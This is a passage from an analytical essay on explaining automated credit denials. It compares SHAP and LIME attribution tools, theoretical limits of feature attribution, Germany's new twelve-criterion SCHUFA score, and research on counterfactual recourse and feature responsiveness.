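On the complex models, the tools that used positive SHAP values were clearly the best, and LIME was only a little better than picking features at random. The SHAP tools that ignored the sign came in between, with up to 24% of neighbours approved, so a supplier's statement that it uses SHAP doesn't establish that its reasons are good. On the logistic regression, SHAP did better in the neighbour test and LIME did better in the perturbation test, so the conflict between measures also occurs with real credit records.

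The best tools look excellent on the nearest neighbour test and modest on the perturbation test. Blattner and colleagues attribute this difference to correlation between features. Applicants who share four bad features usually share many related ones, so the nearest neighbour test in effect compares whole records. The perturbation test changes four features out of hundreds and leaves the related ones unchanged.

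The nearest neighbour test is the weaker evidence of faithfulness because a feature that the model never used could pass if it was closely correlated with features the model did use. To guard against this, the researchers also perturbed the feature most correlated with each named one. On the complex models, the features with the largest positive SHAP values always had more effect than those correlated features, while LIME's features did so only 56% of the time.

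The study supports the conclusion that some tools pick out influential features much better than others, but it can't show that the chosen four were the most influential of all. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features, so nobody could take the last step of translating the tools' output into reason codes for an actual notice. The researchers' models had gone through less testing and revision than a lender's would. JPMorgan Chase, a Mastercard centre and the investment firm Flourish Ventures funded the project. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes from the results that some post-hoc methods give reliable information about important aspects of a model's behaviour, that no method was best for every regulatory task, and that the people involved still disagree about whether the information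 is sufficient.

### Different tools, different reasons

The tools often named different features for the same refusal by the same model. Any two tools that used positive SHAP values shared an average of 2.4 out of four features for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3.

The figures only partly support Blattner and colleagues' conclusion that much of the disagreement between the good tools disappears when related features count as the same. Sorting the features into 14 families, such as credit utilisation or age of accounts, raises the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25. It reaches 3.1 only when the features are sorted into four very broad groups, such as "credit card" and "mortgage", and a notice that vague would tell an applicant almost nothing. A better argument for their conclusion is that the features on which the good tools differed were closely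 correlated. Still, if a lender kept its model but switched to another good tool, nearly half of the factors cited for a typical refusal could change.

By then, researchers already knew that attribution methods can give conflicting results. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, ran four methods on one model's prediction about one person, with only 12 features. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the first feature, whereas DiCE gave the largest share to the ninth. Later work found that the measures meant to resolve such conflicts also give conflicting results. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which some of these measures were judged too unreliable for real use. They add an explanation of why the measures diverge and set out what a lender would have to justify in choosing one.

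### What attributions cannot reveal

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) seems hard to reconcile with SHAP's good results in the credit tests. It concerns methods with two properties. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the reference cases. Second, if the model is a sum of separate terms, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up the model's rate of change along a path from the reference to the applicant.

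Suppose that someone who sees only the attributions wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise or lower the model's output. *Sensitivity* is the lowest probability, over all the models that lower it, that the person answers "lower". *Specificity* is the lowest probability, over all the models that raise it, that the person does not. The theorem states that, whatever rule the person uses to read the attributions,

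$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves a total of 1, with a half for each. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the applicant, such as responding to a change and not responding to it. The theorem requires that some reference cases lie outside the range of small changes in question, and that the type of model be flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size are.

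The attributions depend on the model's behaviour all the way from the reference to the applicant, but the question concerns only the applicant's immediate surroundings. An invented case with a single feature makes this concrete. The reference applicant uses 20% of their available credit and the refused applicant uses 80%. Three models give these log-odds of default:

| Utilisation | Model A: risk rises steadily | Model B: risk peaks at 70%, then falls | Model C: risk levels off at 60% |
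|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 80% (applicant) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution to utilisation | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Cutting utilisation from 80% to 75% lowers the estimated risk under model A, raises it under model B and does not change it under model C. The attribution is 2 in all three cases. It correctly describes the effect of cutting utilisation to the reference applicant's 20%, but does not show the effect of cutting it to 75%.

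Requiring that estimated risk never fall as utilisation rises would rule out model B without using the attribution, but it would not rule out model C. An applicant could therefore still act on a correctly computed reason and see no change.

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for the worst case, and a real model might be much better behaved. They therefore trained small neural networks on five standard tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and tested how well attributions revealed the effect of shifting a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the applicant's sometimes did much better. All of these methods give the right answer for a linear model.

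LIME outperformed SHAP in these experiments but did much worse than SHAP on the complex credit models. The two studies tested different claims. Bilodeau and colleagues required the attributions to predict how the model responds to a small change in one feature. Blattner and colleagues required the tools only to name four influential features, and chose the favourable changes themselves. The credit tests therefore support using positive SHAP values to identify factors that weighed heavily in a refusal, which is close to what the law requires. They don't contradict the theorem, which implies that such values are a poor guide to the effect of a small change.

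The remedy is to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, the task is to find out whether changing any of ten features by 5% moves the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Lenders can do this because they have the model, but an applicant with only a notice cannot.

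### Room to choose a flattering explanation

A bank that explains a refusal to someone who may sue has less reason to pick the most revealing explanation than developers looking for faults in their own model. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context, in which the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposing interests. They argue that post-hoc explanations fail in such contexts because the provider has too many defensible options. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data, and which of several models that predict equally well to use. Two such models can make the same decision and still produce different attributions. In one of their examples, a linear regression and a collection of decision trees made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a medical dataset, yet the SHAP values differed for a patient who got the same prediction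 from both.

A lender can keep a feature out of its stated reasons without falsifying anything, by choosing which applicants to use for comparison. Suppose its model relies heavily on occupation, but the lender would rather not put "type of occupation" on its notices. It could compare every refused applicant with approved applicants in the same occupation, and describe this as comparing similar applicants. Switching a feature to a value it already has changes nothing, so the Shapley value for occupation would be zero for everyone and occupation would never appear on a notice.

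An outsider would find it hard to challenge the provider's choice of explanation. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model generally has no unique true reason for a decision, so there is no fixed standard for showing that the provider chose wrongly. Checks can rule out methods that ignore the model altogether, but in their view no check can show which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. They conclude that anyone unwilling to allow the provider this discretion should forbid complex models and require interpretable ones.

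The argument shows that lenders could choose convenient explanations, but it offers no evidence that any have. It also concerns European law, which barely specifies how to compute an explanation. American rules give lenders less choice because their results must be substantially similar to those of an official method. Even under that loose standard, a lender would find it difficult to defend comparing applicants only with others in their own occupation. The claim that no explanation is more correct than another is also too strong once someone has fixed what the explanation must show, since the credit tests found large differences between tools on the same task. A lender that had to settle its method and reference group in advance, and use them for every applicant, would lose much of its freedom to pick a convenient explanation, though it could still choose the whole system to suit its own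 interests.

Suppliers to lenders reject the idea that the denial reasons they provide are loose approximations. The fullest reply is Zest AI's white paper *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025). Zest AI develops credit models for lenders and took part in the FinRegLab and Stanford project. The company agrees that LIME is unreliable, because LIME explains a simpler stand-in for the model. It argues that its own Shapley-based values come directly from the model and that both the FinRegLab and Stanford study and its own testing have confirmed their accuracy.

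For models made of decision trees, software can compute exact Shapley values without building a substitute model, which does remove one source of error. But an exact calculation still needs a reference group, a way of grouping features and a rule for joint effects. The occupation example also holds for exact values, and so does Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which covers integrated gradients, the method Zest AI uses for neural networks.

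The study supports Zest AI less than the company suggests. The best tools all used SHAP, but some other SHAP tools did much worse, and the researchers did not disclose which company's tool produced which result. Zest AI also uses proprietary extensions of SHAP, so results for the standard package don't necessarily apply to its tool.

The company's own test goes further than the study by testing complete reasons instead of single features. It replaces all the features behind a reason in the notice with approved borrowers' values, then reruns the model and the reason-selection method. In the white paper's illustration, an applicant named Marie has a 58% estimated chance of default, and recent delinquencies are the main reason for her refusal. With those delinquencies removed, the estimate drops to 27%. For one real model, the paper reports average score improvements of 15% to 53% for eight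 reasons, which also fell by an average of 5 to 16 places in the ranking after the substitution.

The fall in ranking is weak evidence because the same method produces the ranking before and after the substitution. If that method compares applicants with approved borrowers, giving someone an approved borrower's delinquency record will almost automatically shrink the attribution for delinquencies, whether or not they were a principal reason. The improvement in scores is more informative because the scores come from the model itself. It shows that the stated reasons mattered, but not that they mattered most, since replacing almost any weak part of an application with an approved borrower's values is likely to help. Zest AI gives no figures for reasons that were left off the notice or picked at random. Running the same substitution on the unlisted reasons would provide a comparison.

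## What a short list of reasons leaves out

The reasons on a denial notice can be completely faithful and still leave out most of what determined the decision. Suppose twenty factors each took 5 points off an applicant's score, and the lender names four of them. All four reasons are true and no other factor mattered more, but together they account for only 20 of the 100 lost points. The list is therefore low in completeness, which is how much of what determined the decision an explanation contains.

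The four largest of twenty reasons must cover at least a fifth of the lost points, because the four largest losses can't be smaller than average. In many refusals, the share is higher. For the first refused applicant in Nair and colleagues' demonstration, two reasons covered about 95% of the difference. But even a list that covers nearly all the lost points omits a great deal. For example, a notice might list four reasons, which are recent inquiries, length of credit history, credit usage and number of accounts.

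| What the list omits | Example |
|---|---|
| Size | Inquiries may have cost the applicant 21 points or 150. |
| Direction | Her credit usage may have been too high or, in some models, too low. |
| Threshold | Three inquiries may be harmless and a fourth may cost 40 points. She may have missed the passing score by 1 point or by 100. |
| Interaction | Her short history may count against her only because her credit usage is also high. |
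| Near misses | Number of accounts cost her 20 points and time at her address cost 19, so only the first is on the list. |
| Treatment of other applicants | The model may penalise all seasonal workers, but she has an office job. |

The list also omits everything that counted in the applicant's favour. Regulation B allows nearly all of these omissions, although a near miss may count as a principal reason, which the list must include.

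### How much information a list can hold

Information theory offers a rough measure of the loss. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The CFPB's main checklist is a menu of 24 reasons, counting the line marked "other". If a lender ticks between one and four of them, the number of possible lists is

$$\binom{24}{1}+\binom{24}{2}+\binom{24}{3}+\binom{24}{4}=24+276+2{,}024+10{,}626=12{,}950$$

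A list of reasons holds less than 14 bits of information, because there are 12,950 possible lists and the base-2 logarithm of 12,950 is 13.7. If the order of the reasons also carries meaning, there are 267,744 possible lists and the figure rises to 18 bits.

If the model takes 20 features as input, each with ten possible levels, there are 10²⁰ possible records, and specifying one takes about 66 bits. On average, nearly eight quadrillion records share each unordered list of reasons.

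These figures are upper limits, except that a lender can add information to the list by writing anything on the "other" line. Real records cluster around common patterns, and some reasons appear far more often than others, so both the record and the list usually hold less information. The applicant already knows much of her own record, so the more serious omission is information about the model. A points table for the same 20 features has 200 entries. If each entry is a whole number from 0 to 99, the table can hold about 1,300 bits, roughly a hundred times as much as the list. A model with interactions between features may need far more.

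Raising the limit from four reasons to six would add just under 4 bits. Printing the points lost beside each of four reasons, again from 0 to 99, would add as many as 27 bits, about twice what the list itself holds. A lender could therefore reveal more by adding numbers than by adding reasons. But bits measure how much a notice can convey, not how useful it is. An applicant whose credit report wrongly shows a bankruptcy may need only one phrase to find the mistake.

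### Two models, one notice

A list of reasons can account for every lost point and still reveal little about the model. In an invented example, two lenders each start applicants at 260 points, make deductions and approve anyone with at least 200.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history under three years | −30 | −30 |
| Recent inquiries | −10 for each | −40 for one or more |
| Seasonal work | No deduction | −70 |

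Dana is an office worker with a two-year credit history and four recent inquiries. Both lenders give her a score of 190 and refuse her. Both compare her with the same reference applicant, an office worker with a long history and no inquiries, who scores 260. Under either model, Dana loses 40 points for her inquiries and 30 for her short history, which accounts for the full 70-point difference. Both lenders give her the same two reasons in the same order, based on identical attributions.

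The models treat other people very differently.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 190, refused | 190, refused |
| Dana with three inquiries instead of four | 200, approved | 190, refused |
| Office worker, long history, seven inquiries | 190, refused | 220, approved |
| Seasonal worker, long history, no inquiries | 260, approved | 190, refused |

Dana's notice doesn't show that the second lender refuses a seasonal worker with an otherwise perfect record. Printing the points beside her reasons wouldn't help, because the points are the same under both models. The seasonal worker's notice would have to list occupation, so someone with many notices from each lender could tell the models apart, but Dana has only her own.

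### Rationalisation or idealisation

Scholars disagree about whether a simplified account of a complex model explains anything. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that post-hoc methods produce rationalisations, reasons made up afterwards that may have had nothing to do with the decision. Their main example is LIME, which takes its reasons from a simpler model that imitates the complex one that made the decision. The simpler model can't match the complex one everywhere, because if it did, the lender could use it to make the decisions and drop the complex model.

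Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design". They add that the explanations are not unique, because there is no single mathematically correct way for LIME to measure how similar two cases are, how accurate its imitation of the model is, or how simple that imitation is. They think lawmakers who demand the real reasons for automated decisions will get a substitute.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out an earlier version of this objection. Its premises are that the explaining model calculates something different from the original, that it reproduces the original's results imperfectly, and that an explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide significant understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects.

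One of his examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law treats gas molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, but the effect is tiny over a well-understood range of conditions, and students who learn the law understand gases better. Biologists go further when they explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which is plainly false, but it isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

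Philosophers of science call such deliberate misrepresentations idealisations. According to Fleisher, they can make a model simple enough to understand, mark the factors that make no important difference, and set aside factors that do matter but would obscure the pattern of interest. He argues that LIME does all three. It treats some features as if they had no influence, which is strictly false, and so draws attention to the features where a small change would alter the result.

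Both sides require the reasons to be true. In Fleisher's example, a lender tells a loan applicant that their income was too low. If something else drove the decision, the lender has failed to respect the applicant's right to an explanation. The two sides disagree about whether leaving things out, or calculating the reasons separately, makes the explanation untrue or useless.

The charge of rationalisation fails in Dana's case because her reasons come directly from the points that each model deducted, not from an imitation of the model. Exact Shapley values also come directly from the model, so Babic and Cohen's argument about imitations doesn't apply to them in its original form.

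The charge is correct if the second lender builds an imitation of model B from the records of past applicants who nearly all worked in offices. The imitation could easily leave out seasonal work. It would still give Dana the right reasons, but it would score the seasonal worker at 260 and give no reason to refuse them, so any reason the lender took from it would be false.

Fleisher's defence works for the question of why the lender refused Dana, because she learns which two facts lowered her score. But on his own account, understanding includes being able to use the information in an explanation, for instance to work out what would have happened if the facts had been different. Dana can't tell whether three inquiries would have been few enough, since they would have been under model A but not under model B.

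The comparison with the gas law is weakest for the factors that the list omits. An idealisation needs known limits. Physicists know when they can safely ignore the attraction between molecules, but a denial notice doesn't state any such limits. Dana sees no mention of occupation and may conclude that the lender ignores it, which would be wrong under model B. The lender could prevent this mistake at almost no cost by adding a sentence saying that other factors may count for other applicants, although Dana still wouldn't know what those factors were.

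Fleisher claims only that nothing in principle stops post-hoc methods from providing understanding. He would judge them as scientists judge other models, by how well they fit and predict the behaviour they describe. He accepts that many current uses may fail because different methods give conflicting explanations. His argument therefore supports a simplified explanation, such as a short list of reasons, only if it has passed tests like those in the FinRegLab and Stanford study.

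### Arguments for withholding detail

Lenders and credit bureaus have several reasons to leave detail out of their explanations. One is that readers have limited attention, which is why the CFPB suggests listing at most four reasons for a denial. A full account of a model with hundreds of features would be useless to nearly everyone who received it, and extra detail can also make readers worse at spotting mistakes.

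Another reason for secrecy is gaming, when people change a feature to improve their score without becoming more likely to repay. Basic Thinking (2022), a German business site, reported that SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, officially kept its scoring formula secret to prevent manipulation. The risk varies greatly between features. Someone in financial trouble who learns that inquiries lower their score can stop applying for credit for a few months and look safer than they are. But nobody can quickly build up a twenty-year history at one address, and a person who improves their score by paying bills on time has become a better risk. The fear of gaming therefore justifies some secrecy about features that are easy to change and only loosely connected to repayment, but not about the whole model.

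Companies also want to protect trade secrets. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) points out that whatever a lender or credit bureau reveals to one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long. A competitor could collect explanations and reconstruct part of the model. But secrecy also protects companies from criticism. Bauer and colleagues argue that it can strengthen the market power of companies with opaque models, because customers, regulators and competitors can't judge how good the models are. The EU's highest court has ruled that trade secrecy is not an absolute defence for companies.

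Privacy limits the use of real people as comparisons. A lender could explain a refusal concretely by describing the most similar applicant it approved, but in a small town the refused applicant might recognise that person. Averages over many applicants avoid this problem, as does publishing the points table, which contains nobody's record.

### Using a model that people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further in a 2019 article, arguing that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes (models too complex for people to follow) and use interpretable models instead. People can follow an interpretable model's whole calculation, so it needs no separate explanation. If Dana had the table of deductions for models A and B, she could work out her own score, how one fewer inquiry would change it, and how the models treat seasonal workers.

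Interpretability is a matter of degree. Babic and Cohen consider a decision tree with two or three "if–then" statements clearly interpretable, and a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers clearly uninterpretable. Some researchers count logistic regression as interpretable, but the reader has to understand that its terms add up on a log-odds scale. Even a model that only adds up terms can have too many for anyone to follow.

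An interpretable model doesn't make a decision transparent if the lender keeps the model secret. Fleisher distinguishes three sources of opacity: the owner withholds the model, the audience lacks the technical knowledge to understand it, or the model is too complex even for its developers. Rudin's proposal directly addresses only the third. American lenders have used points tables for decades but still gave the applicants they refused only four short phrases as reasons.

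The main objection to simple models is that they may predict less accurately. Rudin replies, in Fleisher's summary, that interpretable models often do about as well as neural networks. Fleisher accepts this for many uses but reports that many developers see a significant advantage for neural networks in tasks such as image recognition and translation. Evidence from image recognition has little bearing on lending, because credit records, unlike images, are already tables of meaningful quantities, such as the number of late payments. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless hold that complex models often predict credit risk better, because they can pick up patterns across many features. Babic and Cohen accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, and would rather have lawmakers confront that loss of accuracy than pretend that post-hoc explanations remove it.

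A lender can use its own data to measure the cost of replacing a complex model with a simple one. Suppose it approves 80,000 of 100,000 applicants with either model, and 3% of the approved borrowers default under the complex model but 3.2% under the simple one. The simple model leads to 160 more defaults. The lender could compare the losses from those defaults with the benefit of a score that every applicant can check. For a fair test, both models need access to the same data. Otherwise, a simple model with 12 features may do worse than a complex one with 600 merely because it has less information.

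### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

Germany is now trying something close to Rudin's proposal on a national scale. SCHUFA holds data on more than 68 million people, and German companies consult it before approving loans, mobile phone contracts and purchases on account. On 17 March 2026, after court rulings had made greater openness hard to avoid, it introduced a score with twelve criteria. The old method used about 250 data attributes according to Huertas (2026), in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, while other reports give about 100 criteria. The new score runs from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent credit score.

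Each criterion has a fixed scale of points, and the score is their sum. The German technology site mobiFlip lists the maximum for each in mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Condition for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | None or one |
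| Time at current address | 94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years or more |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years or more |
| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 61 | No loan or a short term |
| Property loan | 55 | Has one |
| Identity check | 38 | Completed |
| Age of newest credit line | 36 | Two years or more, or no credit line |
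| Instalment loan status | 19 | Loan successfully repaid |

This table and the scales behind it supply nearly everything that an American notice omits. For example, SCHUFA gives 264 points to a person without payment defaults. Someone who has just settled a default gets 100, rising to 135 after one year and 152 after two. If nothing else changed, a person with 850 points who defaulted and then paid would drop to 686, from "excellent" (776 and above) past "good" (709 to 775) to "acceptable" (642 to 708). SCHUFA calculates no score while the default remains unpaid. Apart from that rule, the points for each criterion are added together, and one criterion's points never depend on another.

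A published table also lets people examine how the score treats others. The criteria for the age of a card, a bank contract and an address, and for a property loan, are worth 299 points in total. Someone with none of these points but full marks everywhere else would score 700, nine short of "good". In cash-online's *Schufa stellt Bonitätssystem um*, a lawyer at the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia says younger people have no chance of a good score because they lack a long financial history and move more often. That is a little too strong, since a few points for an older bank account would close the gap, but the table confirms the disadvantage, which no single applicant's list of reasons could do.

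SCHUFA's published formula hasn't satisfied everyone. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the German consumer federation vzbv, collects complaints made to advice centres between March and May 2026. People reported that their rating fell although their finances hadn't changed, and that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general information. One man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. The federation chose unusually striking cases and warns that they don't show how common such problems are. According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down.

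Some of these complaints are about things a transparent formula can't settle. People want to know why their rating changed, but explaining that would also require the old formula, which was secret. Others object to the criteria themselves, which people can think unfair even when they fully understand the calculation. One man asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA answers that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. That explains why the criterion helps to predict default, but it doesn't answer the objection that a reliable payer shouldn't lose points for moving house.

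SCHUFA's evidence for the new score's accuracy is limited. The company says the score still predicts well and that tests by its corporate customers confirm this, but Huertas reports no figures from those tests. He warns that using fewer criteria may make the score less precise, and that lenders may need additional data or models of their own. If lenders add them, applicants will be unable to check much of the complexity, because it will have moved from the score to the lender's decision.

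Reports from September 2026 suggest that some of this complexity remains. According to *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026), the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA offers other scores beside the new one, some of them more complex, including one for mortgages. Companies can also request additional credit data. SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less transparent than it claims, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

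When SCHUFA introduced its new score, it said about 25% of the companies that had used its old industry scores had adopted the new one. It expected about 50% to do so by the end of 2026 and gave them until the end of 2028 to switch. Until then, a customer may calculate the published score correctly and still be refused based on an older one. A lender that uses the new score may also consider income, which isn't among the twelve criteria.

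## Whether acting on the reasons changes the decision

A refused applicant will often try to fix the reasons on the notice and apply again, but fixing one may not change the decision. The applicant in the points-table example scored 350 and needed 400. A lender using the first official method would list length of credit history first, yet a perfect history alone would have raised her score only to 390. Perfect utilisation alone would have raised it to 410, and a perfect payment record alone to exactly 400.

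A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. One that is true of this applicant is "With a perfect payment record, you would have got the loan." Recourse is a change the applicant can make that would reverse the decision. This counterfactual gives her none, because she can't undo her late payments. Lowering her utilisation may give her recourse, because she can pay down her cards if she has the money. A principal reason doesn't have to provide a counterfactual or recourse. History length is a principal reason because she fell furthest short on it, even though improving it would not have been enough to reverse the decision.

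The difference arises because, as *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) puts it, counterfactual explanations explain a decision while attributions explain a score. The factor that lowered a score most may not be the one that would most easily raise it above the threshold. Even a true counterfactual isn't enough for recourse because, as Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020), people learn from it where they need to get to, but not how to get there.

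The case for offering recourse is partly moral. A loan is usually a means to something else, such as a home or a car to get to work. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people who know how to avoid a refusal can pursue those goals deliberately instead of relying on luck.

### What has to be true for the advice to work

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind the belief that such explanations are useful to the people who receive them.

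One assumption behind these explanations is that each change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that he needs another $5,000 of income. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops to zero, and the lender may refuse him again for that reason. If he waits for a raise, his length of employment grows in the meantime, and a smaller raise might be enough. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) notes that two changes can each be possible but not together. For example, the applicant can't build up time in his present job while moving to a better-paid one.

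Another assumption is that the lender can tell from its data which change is smallest. To compare income in dollars with employment in years, the lender has to convert one into the other, usually based on how widely each varies among past applicants. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. A lender that treats a year as equivalent to $5,000 would recommend waiting, since $8,000 counts as 1.6 years, while one that treats a year as equivalent to $10,000 would recommend earning more. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant, who may have a promotion coming or a sick parent to look after.

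The advice also assumes that the credit decision can be separated from the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs the health insurance that comes with a new job won't stay in the old one to lengthen their employment record. People may hurt their chances of approval by changing something the lender didn't mention. An applicant who learns only that she should earn more and owe less has no reason to think that changing jobs could count against her.

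The last assumption is that the model stays the same, responds to each factor in one consistent direction, and produces only a yes or a no. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so an applicant may spend a year meeting a target that no longer applies. Some legal scholars have proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise that the lender must keep. A model might also score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would lose the advantage. Finally, lenders set interest rates as well as approving or denying loans, and the change that would get someone an expensive loan may be quite different from the one that would get them a cheap loan.

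All four assumptions can fail for ordinary applicants, and the obvious remedies create other problems. Barocas and colleagues observe that a lender could tailor its advice only by learning much more about people's health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy. It could instead offer many alternatives and let applicants choose, but someone with enough of them could reconstruct the model. The lender also decides which change to recommend, and can pick the one that leads to its most profitable loan. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations.

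### How often a listed feature would help

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often the features on a list offer recourse. Their responsiveness score is the proportion of possible changes to one feature that would get the applicant approved. For feature *j* of applicant *x*, it is

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approve}\;\big|\;a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

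*f* is the model, and *A*ⱼ(*x*) is the set of changes the applicant could make to feature *j*, including any side effects on other features. For example, applicants can't change their age at will, but adding three years to an account history also makes them three years older. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen change to feature *j* alone will succeed.

In one of their small examples, an applicant aged 24 has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes to her number of loans would therefore get her approved, so that feature scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor is the only possible change to the guarantor feature and would also get her approved, so that feature scores 1, while age scores 0.

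The researchers trained three types of model on three public sets of loan data, including one on home equity lines of credit (HELOC), loans secured on the borrower's house. They divided most quantities into yes-or-no features, such as whether utilisation is at least 50%, so they could check every possible change. For each refused applicant, they listed the four features with the highest scores from SHAP, the package that estimates Shapley values, and did the same with LIME. The table gives the results for two of the model types. The first three columns of figures divide up the refused applicants, and the last shows how often SHAP found a feature that would have been enough by itself to change the decision.

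| Data and model | One feature is enough | Several must change | No path to approval | SHAP list includes a feature that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.7% |
| HELOC, decision trees | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 17.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| German credit, decision trees | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
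| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit, decision trees | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 56.7% |

For logistic regression on the HELOC data, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature whose change alone would have changed the decision. Most of these failures were unavoidable, because 59% of refused applicants had no such feature. SHAP found one for a little over half of the other 41%. It did much worse on the German data, where about 70% of refused applicants had such a feature and SHAP found one for almost none of them.

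Leaving unchangeable features off the list helps only a little. When Cheon and colleagues restricted SHAP to features that people can change in principle, the share of HELOC lists with a sufficient feature rose from 22.7% to 29.7%. An applicant may be able to change an important feature and still not reach the threshold.

The exact percentages depend on debatable choices about what people can change. The researchers let applicants raise their income to any level, which overstates recourse. But in the German data they treated the size and length of the loan as fixed, although many applicants could ask to borrow less. They also ranked individual features, whereas a lender would first group related ones into reasons. The rankings in their appendix ignore the sign of the SHAP value, as the weaker SHAP tools in the FinRegLab and Stanford study did. If the researchers made the lists the same way,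 a lender that used only positive SHAP values might do better.

### How much to change, and in which direction

Even a feature that offers recourse can mislead an applicant who doesn't know how far to change it. In a further test, Cheon and colleagues kept quantities such as utilisation and income as continuous numbers and trained a decision-tree model on the Give Me Some Credit data. One refused applicant was using 99% of the available credit. The model would approve this person at a utilisation below 50.4% or between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not between 50.4% and 65.1%. With a credit limit of $10,000, paying the balance down from $9,900 to $6,600 would get the applicant approved, but paying it down to $5,500 would not.

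Income was on 48.1% of the SHAP lists in this test, but changing it alone could have led to approval in only about a fifth of those cases. Sometimes the necessary change was in an unexpected direction, as for one applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who could get the loan only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of lists included any feature that could lead to approval when changed alone, did so consistently beyond some threshold, and had to move in the direction most people would expect. No list consisted entirely of such features.

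Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a lender would use a model that scores people higher for earning less. The example doesn't refute them, because it comes from a research model whose inputs could move the score in either direction. The model also ranked the applicants it was trained on much more accurately than new ones, which suggests that some of its odd results were noise. The one-direction constraint that Nair and colleagues recommend would prevent both examples.

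That constraint would not solve the larger problem. Logistic regression already responds to each feature in a single direction, yet under that model 36.8% of refused HELOC applicants needed several changes to be approved and 22.2% had no path to approval.

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing the listed features by responsiveness score instead. Every feature on such a list could reverse the decision by itself, because the list includes only features that can. For logistic regression on the HELOC data, only 41% of refused applicants would get a list. The researchers suggest withholding explanations from people with no path to approval and alerting the developers or regulators. They also suggest warning people who need several changes that one won't be enough. An American lender couldn't adopt this as its notice, because Regulation B entitles every refused applicant to the principal reasons,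 including people who can do nothing about them.

The one direct comparison among these studies found no clear advantage in replacing lists of reasons, like those lenders give, with exact instructions. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos had 100 people act as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had rejected for internships. The participants saw either a counterfactual explanation, with the exact improvement needed in each skill, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. They then chose courses for each student to take before reapplying. The students succeeded 78.5% of the time with counterfactual explanations and 77.2% with lists.

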